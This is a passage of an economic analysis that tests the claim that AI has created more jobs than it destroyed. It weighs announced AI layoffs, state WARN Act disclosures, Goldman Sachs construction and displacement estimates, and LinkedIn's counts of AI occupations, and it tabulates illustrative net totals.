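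The business news site CFO Dive lists Snap, which cut about 1,000 jobs, and the payments company Block among the companies that announced AI-driven layoffs in 2026. Such an announcement is easiest to believe if the company keeps producing as much as before with fewer people, and hardest to believe if it drops products or quietly hires contractors for the same work. Companies sometimes find out afterwards what the tools can't do. Ford, for example, needed several hundred new engineers to check its automated tools.

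Meta's 8,000 cuts in May are harder to classify because the company was also spending enormous sums on data centres. So was Oracle, whose workforce fell from 162,000 to 141,000 in its last fiscal year. Oracle reported that fall in its annual filing in June and discussed the adoption of AI separately, according to National Law Review, but this doesn't establish that one caused the other. Either company could have cut staff because AI did the work or because it needed money for chips.

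Employers' predictions have also been a poor guide to what they do. In a New York Fed survey published in September 2025, a handful of firms expected to make AI-related layoffs soon. About the same share had expected to a year earlier, but very few followed through, HR Dive reported. Some firms had instead reduced hiring, which layoff counts don't include. AI has improved a great deal since then, so Procter & Gamble's plan for 2030 may prove more accurate.

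### Which cuts count against Altman's claim

The phrase "AI layoff" covers at least three kinds of events, which have different implications for the claim that AI has created more jobs than it has destroyed.

A job is lost to AI if AI now does the work. If an insurer used to need 300 claims handlers and now needs only 200 because of AI, 100 jobs have been lost through the displacement effect. Jobs the insurer cuts because it only believes AI can do the work are also lost to AI, although the loss is temporary if it has to rehire.

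A company may also cut staff to pay for AI. For example, it could dismiss 1,000 people who cost $200,000 a year each and spend the $200 million on chips and electricity. AI may do none of their work, and the company may just do less of it. Andy Challenger said in April, according to Lichtenberg, that the money for those roles was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves. Lichtenberg also reports that companies' AI-related capital spending worldwide will exceed $1 trillion in 2026.

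These cuts count against Altman's claim under the definition of net job creation, even though AI didn't replace anybody, because the jobs would still exist if the company had not been investing in AI. The same spending also creates jobs, such as that of an electrician wiring a data centre. Anyone who counts her job as created by AI also has to count the jobs that a company cut to pay her as destroyed by AI.

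If a company used AI only as a pretext for a layoff, the layoff doesn't count against Altman's claim, because the company would have dismissed the same people without AI.

Nobody knows how the 214,218 cuts divide among these cases. AI removed about 86,000 jobs if 60 percent of the cuts were pretexts, and about 171,000 if 20 percent were. Both figures are around a tenth of one percent of American payroll employment. The losses could be higher than either figure, because the tally leaves out cuts at companies that avoided naming AI, jobs cut in small batches, and most of the vacancies that employers never advertised. The announced layoffs are weak evidence against Altman's claim, since even a modest number of new jobs could outweigh them.

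### What New York's checkbox has shown

New York's version of the WARN Act requires employers to give the state's labour department advance notice of large layoffs. Since March 2025 the state has used the notice form to ask whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and an employer that ticks the box must name the technology, according to National Law Review.

Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* found that 162 employers in New York filed more than 750 layoff notices in nearly a year, affecting almost 28,300 workers, and none gave AI as the reason. Nationwide, employers blamed AI for about 4.5 percent of the cuts they announced in 2025. At that rate, New York employers would have attributed nearly 1,300 of the layoffs to AI.

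The gap could mean that companies claim AI layoffs to investors but not on an official form, which would be good evidence of AI washing. It could equally mean that they hide real AI layoffs from the state. In *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), the employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb says that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether companies must answer. Companies also filed the notices before most of the 2026 surge. New York's result is therefore more a reason to distrust what companies report, in public or on the form, than evidence that AI caused no layoffs.

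California will require more detail. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 951 on 30 September 2026, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), and it takes effect in July 2027. When AI causes a mass layoff, the employer's notice will have to list the job functions that AI will automate, and the state will publish quarterly totals, CalMatters reports. Employers will find it much harder to bluff about a list of functions than about a ticked box, because the dismissed workers know what their jobs involved. But employers will still decide whether AI was the cause.

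New York's legislature has gone further by passing a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, whether or not they lay anyone off (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). In August the bill's sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

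To find out how many layoffs AI caused, a government would need to ask every employer that makes large layoffs, whether or not it blames AI, which tasks the dismissed people did, who or what does those tasks now, and how much the company spends on AI. It would need to ask again a year later. If software handles the same amount of work with no new staff or contractors, AI replaced the workers, but not if the company has rehired or moved the work abroad. If nobody does the work any more and the AI budget has grown by about as much as the wage bill shrank, the company spent the savings on AI hardware.

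Such a register would still miss people employers never hired. An early version of the California bill addressed this by requiring employers to notify the state when AI led them to permanently stop hiring for an occupation, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis.

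## Jobs from building data centres, and an attempt at a total

The best-documented jobs that exist because of AI are on building sites. Lichtenberg reported that in December 2026 the Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs estimated employment in construction work exposed to data centres at 319,000 above trend since 2022. Goldman Sachs also published the best-known estimate of job losses from the use of AI. Subtracting those losses from the construction figure can give a positive or negative result.

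### What "above trend" means

Goldman's 319,000 is an estimate of how far employment in the trades that do much of the work on data centres, such as electrical contracting and heating and cooling installation, has outgrown construction employment in general. It isn't a headcount of people building data centres. The estimate assumes that without data centres these trades would have grown in line with the rest of the industry. But electricians also wire factories and hospitals, and not every data centre runs AI.

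The comparison can also count a worker twice. Suppose the exposed trades employ 2 million people and the rest of construction employs 6 million. Data-centre builders then hire 200,000 people away from the rest, which leaves total construction employment unchanged. The exposed trades grow to 2.2 million, while the rest shrinks by 3.3 percent. If the exposed trades would otherwise have shrunk at the same rate, to 1.93 million, they appear to be 267,000 workers above trend.

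Data centres seem to draw workers from other projects, though nobody knows how many. Data centres pay up to 30 percent more than typical construction work, according to ITIF's *Construction industry facing worker shortage driven by growth of data centers* (2026), and the construction industry was already short of about 439,000 workers in November 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the economist Anirban Basu said these lucrative projects worsen worker shortages for apartments, factories and healthcare facilities.

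Other workers might have been idle without the boom, since firms in an industry survey described in SmartBrief's *Construction in 2026* were pessimistic about building shops, private offices and hotels. Data centres are also bringing new people into the trades. Google has committed $50 million to help the electrical workers' union raise its yearly intake of apprentices from 19,500 to 30,000, according to LinkUp's *Where AI is growing labor demand*. But if a new apprentice leaves a warehouse job, total employment rises only if the warehouse replaces her. With unemployment near 4 percent, it is unlikely that all 319,000 jobs are additional.

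The estimate has also moved oddly. It was 216,000 in March, according to Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), and 212,000 at the end of May. It then rose by 107,000 in about six months, or 18,000 a month, twice the 9,000 a month Goldman had reported in the spring. Building may have sped up, but revised data or a weaker trend in the rest of construction could also explain part of the jump.

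### Temporary and permanent jobs at Saline Township

In June 2026 OpenAI and its partners held a ceremony at a data-centre campus in Saline Township, Michigan. OpenAI's *Building the infrastructure for the Intelligence Age in Michigan* (2026) says the company expects the project to create more than 2,500 union construction jobs and 450 permanent jobs on site. It also promises 1,500 jobs across the county and 1,000 indirect ones, which are much harder to check.

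These are forecasts from a company that wants local support, and fewer people were actually at work. Oracle (2026), which will share the campus with OpenAI, thanked the "more than 700" tradespeople then on site. They had worked over 300,000 hours, about a year of full-time work for 150 people. When Altman posted his claim a few weeks later, the site was probably providing several hundred construction jobs rather than 2,500.

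Construction jobs are temporary, but those that existed in July 2026 still count towards a claim about AI's effect so far. If the average construction job at Saline lasts two years, 2,500 of them amount to 5,000 years of work. The 450 permanent staff would take about 11 years to do as much.

Saline's ratio of more than five temporary jobs to each permanent one isn't unusual. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* that the American Edge Project, an advocacy group, expects the boom to create about 4.7 million temporary construction jobs and 697,000 permanent ones. That is nearly seven to one. The totals are forecasts, so they are weak evidence of how many people the boom employs now.

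Builders stay in work only if companies keep starting new sites, so employment above trend can fall even if no data centre closes. Goldman already thinks AI's boost to the American economy is nearing its peak (Lichtenberg, 2026). But LinkUp reports that the bank expects only 50 to 60 percent of planned capacity to open on schedule. Delays would spread the building work over more years.

### AI companies, suppliers and new occupations

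The companies that develop the large AI models employ few people. LinkedIn's *Labor Market Report* (2026) put their average workforce at 2,400, and half of them had 800 or fewer employees. Their headcount had grown 92 percent in a year, but 20 firms of average size would still employ only 48,000 people worldwide.

LinkedIn's count of jobs in new AI occupations is much larger, with at least 1.3 million created worldwide between 2023 and 2025. About 774,000 of these were for data annotators, who label and correct the examples from which AI models learn. The rest included AI engineers and forward-deployed engineers, who fit AI into a customer's work. About 639,000 of the jobs were in the United States, according to CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says*. That figure leaves out temporary construction work, according to a press report reproduced by Human Progress.

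This is probably the best count of its kind, but it measures gross gains. A software engineer who becomes an AI engineer fills a new AI job, while her old one may disappear. Companies also rename jobs when a title becomes fashionable. LinkedIn writes that these roles "didn't exist five years ago", which is wrong for annotators, since researchers were paying people online to label images in the late 2000s. Annotators also often work by the task, so many will not appear in payroll figures.

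In the same report, LinkedIn made a claim as strong as Altman's six months before he did: "In the near term, AI is creating more jobs than it is replacing." LinkedIn supports this with its count of new jobs and with evidence that interest rates explain most of the slowdown in American hiring. The evidence on interest rates suggests that AI has destroyed few jobs, but LinkedIn did not count the losses. LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft, which has invested heavily in AI.

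LinkedIn separately credits data centres with more than 600,000 net new jobs worldwide in a single year. That is enough to staff more than 1,300 campuses like Saline's, at 450 permanent jobs each. But the figure includes people who work away from the sites, such as software engineers, and many of them would have had similar jobs without AI. The World Economic Forum (2026) calls all of these jobs "AI-enabled", although data centres also have uses other than AI, such as storing photographs and running ordinary websites.

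Good counts are harder to find for chips and power. LinkUp reports that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC went from almost no advertised jobs in Arizona to more than 250 in about a year, but these are vacancies at one company. American makers of fabricated metals, computers and electronics added a combined 6,500 jobs in November 2026, though the share due to AI is unknown. A Goldman analyst forecasts that the United States will need to fill roughly 500,000 new jobs by 2030 to meet rising demand for power, but not all the extra power will go to AI.

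Spending on AI hardware creates few American jobs for its size. By late 2026 it was running $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1 percent of GDP. The 319,000 construction jobs are about 0.2 percent of payroll employment. Much of the money buys chips, and factories abroad make most of the advanced ones.

### Goldman's 16,000 jobs a month

In April 2026 the Goldman economist Elsie Peng estimated that AI had reduced US payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year. She separated substitution, where AI replaces workers, from augmentation, where AI makes workers more productive and employers may want more of them.

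Peng combined a score for each occupation's exposure to AI with an index, from economists at the International Monetary Fund, of how far AI complements the people in it. Customer service representatives and interior designers are both exposed, for example, but designers score higher on augmentation because their work is less structured and requires site visits, according to Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026). She then used regression, a statistical method, to relate differences in these scores to differences in how the occupations have fared.

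*AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an estimated loss of 25,000 jobs a month from substitution and a gain of 9,000 from augmentation. The 16,000 is therefore already a net figure, and subtracting the 9,000 again would count those gains twice. Peng also estimated that AI had raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. This is consistent with the monthly figure, since 16,000 jobs a month comes to 192,000 a year, or about 0.1 percent of the labour force.

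However, the 16,000 figure does not fully include hiring for data centres, or the jobs created when AI lowers prices and raises incomes. Peng concluded that the true loss was probably smaller.

The total also depends on how the least exposed occupations would have fared without AI, which a regression can't show. In August, Goldman found that 10 percent exposure was associated with 0.1 percentage points lower annual headcount growth in the United States, according to City AM's *Goldman*. The bank also thinks AI could automate a quarter of American working hours. If average exposure is 25 percent and occupations with no exposure were unaffected, AI lowers annual growth by 0.25 points, or about 400,000 jobs a year, which is twice Peng's figure from the same bank.

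Goldman's update at the end of May put the net loss at 11,000 jobs a month, and Lichtenberg was still citing that number in December. He attributes the improvement to construction, which was adding about 9,000 jobs a month (separate from Peng's 9,000 augmentation jobs). But adding 9,000 jobs to a loss of 16,000 should have left a loss of 7,000. Either monthly losses elsewhere grew by 4,000, or Goldman changed something else.

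It is also unclear whether the 11,000 includes construction, because Lichtenberg describes it as the loss in "AI-affected industries". If it does, the loss from AI outside construction was 20,000 jobs a month.

### Why 319,000 minus 192,000 is the wrong answer

A loss of 16,000 jobs a month comes to 192,000 a year. Subtracting that from 319,000 construction jobs suggests that AI has added 127,000 American jobs.

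This compares one year's losses with gains that built up over about four years. If AI had been reducing employment by 16,000 jobs a month for more than 20 months, the losses would exceed all 319,000 construction jobs. Peng's estimate covers only a year, so it doesn't show when the losses began.

The dates don't match either. Peng's year ended in the spring, Altman posted in July, and the 319,000 estimate is from December. If we use the last estimate before his post, 212,000, the apparent gain shrinks from 127,000 to 20,000.

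Comparing monthly rates avoids the mismatch between one year and four, but the result can still be a net gain or a net loss, depending on the period. In the spring, construction was adding 9,000 jobs a month against Peng's figure of 16,000 lost, a net loss of 7,000. Between June and December, the excess of construction employment over its trend grew by about 18,000 a month against a loss of 11,000, a net gain of about 7,000.

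Some jobs may also be counted twice. Construction managers are among the occupations that Peng's method scores highest for augmentation. If data centres increased their employment, part of her gain of 9,000 comes from the building boom, and adding the 319,000 counts those managers again.

The subtraction leaves out jobs in new AI occupations, chipmaking and power, as well as jobs created when people spend the money AI saves them. It also leaves out some losses, such as freelance work, which payroll figures don't cover. Companies have also cut staff to pay for data centres, and if the total includes the workers who build them, it should include those cuts too.

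The table is an attempt at a better total. It runs to the end of June 2026, just before Altman's post, and uses Goldman's construction estimate from that time. The first column of results assumes that losses began in spring 2025 and ran at 16,000 a month for a year, then 11,000 a month for three months, for a total of 225,000. The second assumes 16,000 a month for the 43 months after ChatGPT's release, or 688,000. That is probably too pessimistic, because far fewer companies used AI in 2023.

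| What the total includes | Losses began in spring 2025 | Losses began with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman's net loss from using AI | −225,000 | −688,000 |
| … plus half the construction jobs | −119,000 | −582,000 |
| … plus all the construction jobs | −13,000 | −476,000 |
| … plus all construction and a quarter of LinkedIn's AI jobs | +147,000 | −316,000 |
| … plus all construction and all of LinkedIn's AI jobs | +626,000 | +163,000 |

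No row is a proper estimate. The shares of construction and AI jobs counted as additional are illustrative, and Goldman's and LinkedIn's figures may overlap. But the table shows roughly how many of the jobs must be additional for Altman's claim to be true. If the losses began in 2025 and all the construction jobs are additional, AI created more jobs than it destroyed as long as just over 2 percent of LinkedIn's AI jobs were additional too. If the losses began with ChatGPT, about three-quarters of LinkedIn's AI jobs had to be additional.

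### Whether the investment boom counts

Construction jobs count as jobs created by AI, because nobody would have hired 700 tradespeople to build the data centre campus in Saline Township if AI did not exist. Without the construction jobs, Altman's claim has to rest on new AI occupations, and many of those depend on the same investment that funds the construction.

But this makes the claim less interesting than it sounds, because AI could have created more jobs than it destroyed without being very useful. If the companies have misjudged demand and half of the new data centres stand empty, the people who built them will still have had jobs because of AI.

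The boom may also be postponing job losses. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, Briggs studied how earlier technologies replaced workers and found that the disruption "is limited when the overall economy is healthy but accelerates during cyclical slowdowns". The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady in good years and dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. Across 25 occupations that past technologies had disrupted, employment fell a further 4 percent over five years for each additional percentage point of national unemployment.

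If AI follows this pattern, the job gains and losses are linked, and it is a mistake to add them up as if they were independent. Investment in data centres supports the wider economy, which gives companies less reason to automate jobs now. An end to the boom could therefore remove the construction jobs and speed up job losses from automation at the same time.

### American jobs or the world's

Altman did not specify a country, and the net change in jobs could be positive in the United States but negative worldwide. If an American bank replaced 1,000 call-centre workers in Manila with software running in a Michigan data centre, the United States would gain some jobs for electricians and technicians and lose none, while the world would lose several hundred jobs overall.

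Goldman Sachs expects the United States to receive just under $600 billion of the roughly $1 trillion invested in AI worldwide in 2026, an unusually large share. The job losses are more spread out. Employment in call centres is 39 percent below trend in the United States, 33 percent below in Canada and 27 percent below in Germany, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement* (2026). AI may not explain all of these shortfalls, but they suggest that a total for the United States alone leaves out many of the jobs lost to AI.

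It also misses gains, because about half of LinkedIn's 1.3 million AI jobs are outside the United States. Adding LinkedIn's 600,000 data-centre jobs makes 1.9 million worldwide, if the two groups don't overlap and every job is additional. The world has roughly 3.6 billion workers, so on those generous assumptions AI has created more jobs than it has destroyed if it has destroyed fewer than one in 1,900. Peng's estimate for the United States is about one in 830 in a single year.

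The rest of the world could easily have lost a smaller share, because billions of people work on farms, in shops or in other jobs that AI has hardly affected. But India and the Philippines, which do much of the rich world's call-centre work, may have lost a larger share.
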